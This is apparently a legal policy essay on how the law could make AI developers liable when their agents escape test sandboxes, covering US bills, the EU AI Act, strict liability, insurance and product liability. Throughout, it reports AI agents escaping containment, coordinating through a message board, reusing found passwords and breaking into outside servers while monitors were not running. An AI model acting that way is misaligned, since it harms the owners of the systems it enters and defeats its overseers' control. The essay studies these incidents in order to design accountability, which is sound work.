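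A separate provision would extend parts of the CFAA to operators, covering anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's summary. Taken literally, those words attribute recklessness to the agent, but the law does not recognise an AI agent's state of mind. Hawley's explanation, that users would be liable for deploying agents recklessly, is easier to apply. In an internal test the developer is also the operator, so a victim or prosecutor could rely on either provision.

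The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA. Such a suit could quickly stop a dangerous series of tests. But an official who found an open connection before any agent had used it might not be able to show even an attempt, so the provision is a weak substitute for giving a regulator the power to inspect.

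The CFAA's existing civil action excludes claims for negligently designed software, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers a badly built sandbox. Congress would also need to make clear that the exclusion does not apply to victims' claims for damages.

### The CLAIM Act and the Senate talks

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of another liability bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) adds that it aims to make it easier to sue developers for damages.

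A statutory right to sue could avoid the economic loss rule, but only if the Act defined harm to include the costs of investigation and repair. For victims like Hugging Face, that may matter more than relaxing the rules on fault.

Trahan had already worked on a different kind of bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their Great American AI Act, also a discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans to address catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents this as a national version of the leading state laws. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its plan, but the plan might not cover outgoing email, as is also true under the state laws.

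Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that a regulator would enforce. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters reported in September that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. The power to demand proof would address a major weakness of negligence law, because an official could ask how a developer isolates its tests without waiting for anything to escape from them. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

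By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that the committee could not take it up until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Democrats then won majorities in Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier models but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

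Part of the disagreement is about how much harm a law should address. Thune and Klobuchar have both spoken of the most consequential risks. Anthropic's draft bill, circulated in October, would make frontier developers test their models and maintain a "robust security programme", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents disclosed so far have caused neither damage over $1 billion nor widespread deaths. Such a threshold may suit an order to withdraw a model, but it would be a poor limit on a containment duty, because an open connection is equally easy to fix whether the agent goes on to copy a payroll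 file or shut down a hospital.

Other proposals are too broad. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing any foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That could cover anything from bad medical advice to addictive chatbots. A duty limited to containment would be much easier to define because it concerns only whether an agent acted on systems it had no permission to use.

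### NIST standards and the Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would direct NIST to develop standards for the secure use of AI agents. These would include "defense in depth", which means several layers of protection in case one fails. NIST would have a year to produce the standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work.

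The bill therefore creates little duty by itself, and its value would depend on how other laws used the standards. A court applying the Hawley-Murphy bill could consult them to decide whether a safeguard was reasonable, and a state could give companies that comply with them a defence, as Ohio does for data security. While nobody knows how well the standards work, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would probably be better than a complete defence, because a victim could still show that a compliant developer had ignored an obvious weakness. NIST would also set standards under Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill about agents that act for consumers online. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these would cover how to verify an agent's identity and actions, while liability for agents that exceed their authorisation remains an open question.

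Gottheimer's stated aim could limit how useful the standards are for containment. He told Axios that the bill would help companies identify the agents on their networks and find out who was behind them, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. But identifying other people's agents is different from keeping one's own agents inside a test, and NIST would need to write separate standards for developers that run models with their filters off.

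### What the EU AI Act already requires

The EU already has a statutory duty that covers part of the problem. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (including those that arise during development), provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

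The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply with Article 55. Developers that sign the code agree to examine several kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. They must decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, use safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and go ahead with developing or using a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

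The security commitments mostly protect the model's weights from theft by outsiders, employees or the model itself. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is closer to containment, but under the Act, a risk is systemic only if it could significantly affect the EU's market or society at scale. A break-in at one company would rarely do that. The Commission could still treat a small break-in as evidence that a developer's safeguards would fail in a larger one, since the duty concerns the risk, regardless of how much damage followed.

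It is less clear whether Article 55 covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation), the obligations should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

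The argument for covering internal use starts with Article 55, which mentions risks from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count later versions built from that run as the same model. Employees may also use an unreleased model to write code for a commercial product, and that use could well be essential to providing a service to others.

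The text seems to support a middle position, in which a developer that sells a model in Europe also has duties covering earlier stages of that model's life, but a model that never reaches the market is largely exempt. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. On this reading, Article 55 would cover that model only if OpenAI had built it from the same training run as a model it sold in Europe. That distinction makes little difference to the people whose servers the model entered. A containment law could close this gap by applying to anyone who runs a sufficiently capable model, whether or not they sell it.

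### A sample duty and the Hugging Face attack

Critics can fairly say that "reasonable containment" tells an engineer very little. But legislators can combine the general standard with a few specific requirements, for example:

> If a developer knows or has reason to know that a model can break into computers, it must take reasonable measures when running the model to confine its actions to systems that the developer has listed in advance and has a right to use. Before running such a model with reduced safeguards, the developer must check from inside the test environment that the model cannot reach anything else. It must also monitor that run and be able to stop it promptly. If the model acts outside the listed systems, the developer must stop all similar runs until it has found and corrected the cause.

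OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are a hard case for this draft because they escaped through unknown flaws. The duty would clearly have applied, since the exercises were meant to measure hacking ability and OpenAI had switched off its classifiers. The list of permitted systems would have included the test machines and the proxy that fetched software packages, but not Hugging Face's servers.

The connection check might not have caught anything. An engineer who tried to open an ordinary website from a test machine would presumably have failed and recorded the environment as sealed. Whether OpenAI took "reasonable measures" is also debatable, since the two sides could argue about the proxy just as they would in a negligence case. The draft is as vague here as its critics fear, and the outcome would depend on expert evidence about costs and risks.

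The requirement to stop and correct the cause gives a firmer answer. After the warnings of May and early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it found but resumed the evaluations without recognising the significance of the agents' message board, and the agents got back online. OpenAI could say that it had corrected every cause it knew of. A regulator could reply, probably with the better argument, that OpenAI had not found the cause because it had not worked out how its agents were coordinating.

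OpenAI could hardly have disputed a breach of the monitoring requirement, because it was not running its monitors on that evaluation. The breach would have begun on the first day, before any agent had left the sandbox, and an inspector could have established it by asking for the monitoring logs. A regulator could also order OpenAI to monitor every such run without repeating the FTC's mistake in *LabMD*, since both the company and a judge would know what the order required.

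## The case for liability without fault

A developer could follow the sample duty fully, and its agents could still escape through a flaw nobody knew about. The victim would then pay for the clean-up. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay instead, because it chose to run the model and the victim had no say. In the 1860s, English judges reached a similar conclusion about a reservoir.

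### The law of things that escape

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded a mine owned by his neighbour Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless himself, and under the negligence law of the time he was not liable for his contractors' carelessness. The House of Lords still ruled for Fletcher in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). It approved the principle that anyone who collects on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril", at least if the use of the land is out of the ordinary.

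The facts resemble those of the tests Irregular built, in which a hired specialist left a way out and the company that ordered the work did not notice. Rylands could not escape liability by blaming his contractors, but English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords limited it to exceptionally dangerous uses of land, excluded claims for personal injury, and allowed only people with an interest in the affected land to sue. A company that rents space on someone else's servers would have little chance of bringing a successful claim.

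Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable too. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* argues that once a tiger has bitten a neighbour, it doesn't matter how well the owner trained or guarded it. Training the tiger corresponds fairly well to aligning a model, and guarding it to containing one. The traditional American rule for dogs is milder, because the owner is strictly liable only after having reason to know that this particular dog is dangerous. That rule may suit AI better, since most people use models for harmless tasks such as drafting emails. Under it, OpenAI would be like the owner of a dog that has bitten before, because its staff had seen agents get onto the internet by late May. A developer could reply that each new model is like a different dog, so an earlier model's behaviour doesn't show that the new one is dangerous.

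### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law, makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. The activity must not be in common usage, and it must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, according to the passage quoted in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil's summary of his law review article.

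Since July 2026 a developer could hardly deny that break-ins are foreseeable. But physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, and none of the disclosed incidents seems to have caused any. A victim could argue that the activity still risks physical harm, because a model that can get into Hugging Face's servers might get into a hospital's. This could persuade a court that the activity is abnormally dangerous, but the developer would still be liable under section 20 only for physical harm, so injured patients could recover damages but Hugging Face could not.

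Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Using AI is common. The Restatement's commentary treats electric lines as common even where a single company runs them, because they are everywhere in the community, and a developer could say the same of its chatbots. A victim would describe the activity more narrowly, as testing a model's hacking ability with its filters off, which only a few companies and institutes do. That description fits most of the 2026 incidents, but not the one in which an agent got into the Medicare portal, because that agent's task was to research public spending.

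Many of the 2026 victims would have trouble meeting the requirement that the risk remain even when reasonable care is taken. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car. He reasoned that ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. By the same reasoning, a court would probably leave the open connections in Irregular's tests to negligence law. The escape at OpenAI is a better candidate for strict liability, because the agents used unknown flaws. But section 20 assumes reasonable care by "all actors", so OpenAI could still point to the flaws on Hugging Face's own servers.

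An activity's usefulness may also matter, because many courts still use an older list of six factors that includes the activity's value to the community. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. But blasting is useful too, and courts have held blasters strictly liable for more than a century. The DT Next editorial cites Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who notes that lawmakers also imposed strict liability on early aviation. Most American states went back to ordinary negligence as flying became common and safer, so strict liability for AI could also be temporary.

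### Weil's argument

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026), Weil begins with the difficulty of proving fault. A victim must first establish what reasonable care means for a frontier model and then prove that the developer fell short. Developers cannot verify that a model is aligned, and they hold most of the evidence. Weil did not think OpenAI's precautions were obviously careless, which now looks generous given the warnings its staff had from May and the monitors it was not running. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. It seems they could do the same when an agent gets out through an open connection, but not when it escapes through a flaw nobody knew about. Weil's premise that fault is hard to prove is therefore much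 stronger for OpenAI's incident than for Anthropic's.

Even a victim with all the evidence probably could not use a negligence claim to challenge how much risky activity a developer undertakes. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares negligence claims against AI developers with a claim against the driver of an SUV, in which the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A court hearing a negligence claim would examine how well OpenAI had isolated those agents, but probably not whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

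Weil's second premise is that a substantial risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. This matters less if good containment almost never fails, because developers would then rarely have to pay for escapes that were not their fault.

The third premise is that a developer who pays for every loss will look for the cheapest way to avoid it. Suppose a developer knows of an experimental alarm that costs $1 million and would prevent an average of $3 million in losses to outsiders. No competitor uses it, and no victim's expert has heard of it. Nobody in a negligence case would blame the developer for leaving it out, so the developer gains nothing by installing it. Under strict liability, installing it would save the developer an average of $3 million in damages. The developer could also run fewer agents or test a weaker model, if either was cheaper.

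This reasoning assumes that victims find out who broke in. If only one break-in in five is discovered, the alarm saves the developer $600,000, which is less than it costs. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so the true share might be even lower. Strict liability therefore needs some way of making developers tell victims what happened.

### Damage too large for the developer to pay

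Strict liability also assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

If the developer can pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million.

An $80 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth the money for society, but the developer would turn it down. It would do so even if the catastrophe were worse, because it can't lose more than its $20 billion.

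Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Suppose the law requires this developer to buy $30 billion of cover on top of the $20 billion it can pay itself. A fair premium would be 0.1% of $30 billion, or $30 million, and the developer would now face an expected cost of $50 million. It would then buy a $40 million precaution, though still not the $80 million one. For this to work, the insurer also has to inspect the developer's precautions and charge less for better ones. If the premium were $30 million whatever the developer did, a precaution would again save it at most $20 million.

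Under the proposal in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the required insurance cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or its investors would put up enough capital instead. In the July column, Weil argues that the requirement should begin at internal deployment or earlier, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test and most AI rules begin to apply only at release.

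Full cover for $100 billion would solve the problem in the example, but Weil accepts that some risks are too large, or too likely to strike many policyholders at once, for anyone to insure. For these, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. A developer would pay them after a near miss, in Weil's sense of a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. (A victim must have suffered some harm, or there is nobody to sue.) To cover the $50 million still missing from the example, the award after each near miss would have to be

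uninsured expected damage ÷ chance of a near miss.

If near misses are 20 times as likely as the catastrophe, their chance is 2% a year and the award is $2.5 billion. The developer can pay that, and its total expected cost rises to $100 million, so it buys the $80 million precaution. If near misses are no more likely than the catastrophe, the award has to be $50 billion, but the developer can pay only $20 billion. Its total expected cost is then $70 million, so it doesn't buy the precaution. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

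Developers could game this. A filter that stopped the near misses but left the catastrophe just as likely would save the developer in the example $50 million and do almost nothing for the public. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Under this proposal, punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the jury another difficult thing to estimate.

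Punitive awards could be very large compared with the harm. Weil imagines an AI system that tricks and coerces 100 people into a drug trial and costs each of them $100,000. If deploying it also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected damage from that risk would be $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop that requirement for AI cases, but it could not override the constitutional limit, and Weil's most ambitious proposal could well fail for that reason.

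As for the 0.2%, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests asking what a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have estimated. For the Hugging Face attack, experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. The agents were seeking only the answers to a test, which suggests that the risk was small. But Weil points out that once they had escaped, their narrow aim was the only barrier left. Weil adds that regulators have to guess at the same number before any failure has shown them how the system behaves. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, although a regulator's bad guess doesn't usually cost one company $2 billion.

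### Porcaro's and Ohm's versions

Keith Porcaro wants courts or state legislatures to class advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", an older term for abnormally dangerous. Porcaro reasons that safeguards will always be imperfect in a system that accepts any input, so some danger to other people's computers will remain. With this classification, judges and juries would no longer have to decipher the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally depended on physical harm, but thinks judges could extend it, especially where a cyberattack injures people.

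Porcaro would hold the user of a model and the company hosting it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both user and host. In other tests the user, the host and the developer might be three different organisations, and the developer would then apparently owe nothing. Weil's proposals focus on the developer.

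Liu reports that Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for a smaller set of harms, those where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That would help only if Congress also relaxed the CFAA's requirement of intentional access for agents. The right to sue would have to cover businesses too, since nearly all the known victims of 2026 were organisations.

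At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". Those words describe strict liability, which goes further than the reasonable-safeguards standard in his own bill.

### The New York and Rhode Island bills

Two state bills come close to Weil's proposal. Under both, if a model does something that would be a tort or crime for a human adult, and the people using or modifying it were not to blame, the developer is liable no matter how careful it was. The bills in effect treat the model as an employee and the developer as its employer. They may go further than employment law, since a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not, in Weil's example, for one who leaves the post to attack a romantic rival. A model that pursued its own goal would resemble the second bouncer, and neither bill has an exception for it.

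Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833) in the New York State Assembly in June 2025. The Assembly's *A08833 Summary* lists no matching Senate bill. Rhode Island's H8052 followed in February 2026 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*). Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a forerunner of H8052 and described its subject as harm "that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025).

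| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations, costing over $100 million | Any AI system |
| Who pays | Whoever first trained the model | Whoever trained or fine-tuned it |
| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| No strict liability if a user or modifier | intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
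| If the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job | Defence to strict liability | Defence to every claim |

Both bills deal with intent, the main obstacle in hacking law, by letting a court presume that a model had whatever state of mind a person behaving the same way would have had. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind.

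The bills are poorly suited to internal tests. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack, the New York bill would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence. OpenAI could therefore avoid strict liability by admitting that it should have anticipated the attack. A short amendment could fix this by disregarding the user's fault when the user is also the developer.

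Rhode Island's defence is a more serious problem because it also covers ordinary negligence. In the haulier's case, suppose a careful human tester who had heard that the whole network was simulated would also have used the clerk's password. The model would then have met the human standard, and the developer would have a complete defence, even to a negligence claim over the open email route. The haulier could end up worse off than if there were no bill. An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), gave developers this defence only against strict liability, as New York's bill does.

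Neither bill requires insurance or mentions punitive damages. BillTrack50 (2025) records no movement on A8833 since it went to committee on January 7, 2026. A Rhode Island committee recommended on March 26 that H8052 be held for further study, and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists no later action.

### What happened when a virus escaped

Even under strict liability, a victim must have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. In *Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), an English judge assumed that foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected nearby cattle. Because the disease spreads quickly, the authorities closed two local markets, and the auctioneers who worked there lost business. They could not recover in negligence because the escape had damaged none of their property. They also lost under the strict liability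 rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* because they had no interest in any land that the virus could have reached.

In 2007 the virus escaped from Pirbright again. In *D Pride and Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), farmers whose animals had not caught the disease sued because they could not move or sell them during the restrictions that followed. The judge dismissed their claims before trial, relying heavily on *Weller*. Farmers whose own cattle had caught the disease would have had a much stronger case, because they had lost property.

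A business that lost sales because Hugging Face was offline would be in the auctioneers' position. Hugging Face is harder to classify. Agents got into its servers, a little like the virus getting into a herd, but a server that engineers can wipe and rebuild has no obvious physical damage. New York's bill may leave Hugging Face without compensation, because it covers only injuries that would satisfy the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and a developer would argue that purely financial losses do not. Rhode Island's bill refers only to "injuries", which is not much clearer about whether financial losses count.

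A statute that let victims recover the costs of investigation and repair could limit that right to the owners of the systems an agent entered. The haulier would get its £30,000, while customers who could not order a lorry that week would get nothing for their lost business. This is harsh, but it limits the developer's liability to an amount an insurer could estimate.

### Useful work, small firms and risks without a price

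Gilrein (2026), testifying against the Rhode Island bill for the trade association TechNet, argued that strict liability is normally for inherently dangerous activities rather than general-purpose technologies, and that ignoring how careful a developer was would remove its incentive to invest in safety. The second claim is mostly wrong, because a developer that pays for every break-in saves money by preventing one. The developer does, however, lose the complete protection from damages that negligence law gives to careful companies. The first claim is stronger against Rhode Island's bill, which covers every AI system, than against a law limited to models that can break into computers.

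Weil answers that strict liability would hold back only AI whose risks exceed its expected benefits. This is true if the developer receives the benefits, but much of the value of a hacking test goes to the public. Weil would make up the difference with grants, tax credits or prizes, though it may be simpler to make safety tests compulsory.

The Rhode Island bill would cover even a two-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and an insurance requirement might put that company out of business. New York's threshold of $100 million in computing costs would exempt it. But liability influences small firms least, because they can't lose more than they own. A company with $5 million in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe expects to lose at most $5,000. An exemption from insurance would therefore go to the developers with the weakest reason to be careful. It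 makes more sense to base the insurance requirement on what a model can do, as Weil proposes, so that a small firm selling a harmless chatbot would need little or no cover.

Insurers may be unable to price these risks. They set premiums from past claims, and hardly any exist for escaped agents. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Weil accepts that insurers and regulators would need better methods of evaluating models. Until those exist, an insurer might refuse to cover a model because it doesn't understand the model rather than because the model is dangerous. Compulsory insurance would then let an insurer with no public responsibilities effectively ban the model.

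The US government faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, and the public bears much of the risk above the cap. Weil rejects this approach for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable model. In Weil's view, developers therefore need a continuing incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. The government could instead insure the largest losses and charge each developer a fee that rises with the risk it creates. That would preserve the incentive and spare developers unpredictable punitive awards, but officials would have to estimate risks that insurers cannot yet price.

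## The case for treating the model as a product

A company that sells a ladder with a cracked rung must compensate the person who falls off it, even if the company took every care in making it. Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability standards for their agents, Krishnan reports. "At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley told the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call. Krishnan also reports that he presented the Hugging Face attack as a failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries.

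Product liability fits agents that people can buy better than it fits the Hugging Face attack. It normally begins when a company sells or supplies something, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. The victim must also prove a defect, which is harder for an agent than for a simple product such as a ladder.

### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the three kinds of product defect that American courts generally recognise. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked rung on a ladder, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every unit, as when a company makes all its ladders too narrow to stand firmly. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

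Copies of a model are identical, so manufacturing defects should be rare. One could arise if a developer accidentally released a version without its filters. A victim might also argue that an agent that hacks a stranger has departed from its intended design, as described in the developer's published rules for its models. If that argument succeeded, the victim would not have to show that a better design existed. But a court would probably treat this as a design defect, since every copy of the model has the same tendency.

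Warnings do little to protect third parties. A developer that knows its agent sometimes uses passwords it finds online should warn its customers, but the owner of a server the agent enters will never read that warning. To win a claim for failure to warn, the owner would have to show that the customer would have read a warning and restricted the agent. Most claims over released agents would therefore be about design.

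### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors can decide on that basis that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but not how a wheel assembly should bend in a collision, which was the issue in *Soule*.

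An agent that breaks into a company's systems while comparing prices looks more like the exploding car, because people can expect it not to do this without understanding machine learning. The Medicare portal is a harder case because its restrictions were weak, and ordinary users may have no settled view of how an agent should behave when a government website denies it data but does not fully block its access.

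The risk-utility test compares the design's dangers with the cost of making it safer. Under the Restatement, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Suppose a furniture shop tells a released agent to collect prices from wholesalers' public web pages. The agent finds a wholesaler's password in a public code repository, logs in and wipes the order book. The wholesaler sues the developer. The wholesaler's expert would do much better to propose software outside the model that lets the agent use only passwords its customer has supplied, because engineers know how to build that and it would have stopped this login. The expert could instead say that the developer should have trained a more obedient model, but would struggle to prove that anyone knew how to build one, or that such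 a model would have left the password alone.

The wholesaler must also show that the change was worth its cost across all the agent's users. Say customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year, and one in a million ends in a break-in that costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is

10 × $50,000 = $500,000.

If the password check prevents nine break-ins out of ten, it saves $450,000. It costs $200,000 to run and wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate tasks at $20 each, which brings the total cost to $220,000. Because the check saves more than it costs, the agent is defective without it. Asking customers to approve every login might stop all ten break-ins, but if they approve 2.5 million logins a year and each interruption costs them 50 cents, the total is $1.25 million, so the developer could reasonably leave that feature out.

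This is close to Hand's formula for negligence, so liability for design is less strict than Hawley's comparison suggests. The wholesaler still benefits, because the court judges the agent rather than the people who made it, and nobody has to prove which manager ignored a warning. California law helps victims more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and this shift in the burden of proof could easily decide a case.

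American product liability also generally requires an injury or property damage, so the economic loss rule is as much an obstacle here as in negligence.

### Models that nobody has bought

The Restatement imposes product liability on companies that sell or otherwise distribute defective products in the course of business. This rule can cover a free chatbot, because a company can distribute something without charging for it, but it normally doesn't cover a model that stays inside the developer's own test environment.

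Some of the 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, were versions of models that customers use. A victim could argue that the version on sale is prone to the same reckless behavior. But the developer had not sold the copy that did the harm, which was running without filters in a test environment that customers never see. The argument is a little stronger if the developer gave the model to an evaluation partner such as Irregular, because the Restatement treats some commercial transactions other than sales as distribution. But the partner still received what it needed for the test, a model that could and would hack.

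Supporters of extending product liability to tests can fairly say that a sale makes no difference to the victim. OpenAI's model was unreleased, but that left Hugging Face no better off. A rule that starts at release also rewards a developer for keeping its most dangerous models in-house. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Sam Altman has floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That condition depends on what a model can do and does not seem to require a sale.

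The main objection is that the idea of a defect makes little sense in a test. Developers test prototypes because they expect to find faults. A model that breaks into the wrong computer during a hacking exercise is still doing the kind of thing its evaluators wanted, and there is no ordinary consumer whose expectations a jury could use to judge it. A court would end up examining the network connection and the monitoring, which are part of the test, not the product. Some of the usual reasons for product liability are also missing, because the developer has not advertised the prototype as safe or earned money from selling it.

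If a carmaker's prototype hits a pedestrian during a road test, the pedestrian would normally sue over how the company ran the test. The same approach seems better for AI tests than product liability, under which juries would have to decide whether an unfinished model was defective. A legislature that wants to cover tests could instead impose a containment duty, or strict liability for running dangerous models.

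### American courts and chatbots

American law has not settled whether conversational software is a product, even once the model is released. The Restatement's basic definition covers tangible goods, and courts have often treated ideas and information differently.

The leading ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became absorbed in it and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's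 view at an early stage of a case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

OpenAI is asking another court in Florida to take a different view. Three suits allege that ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT can be a product, let alone a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

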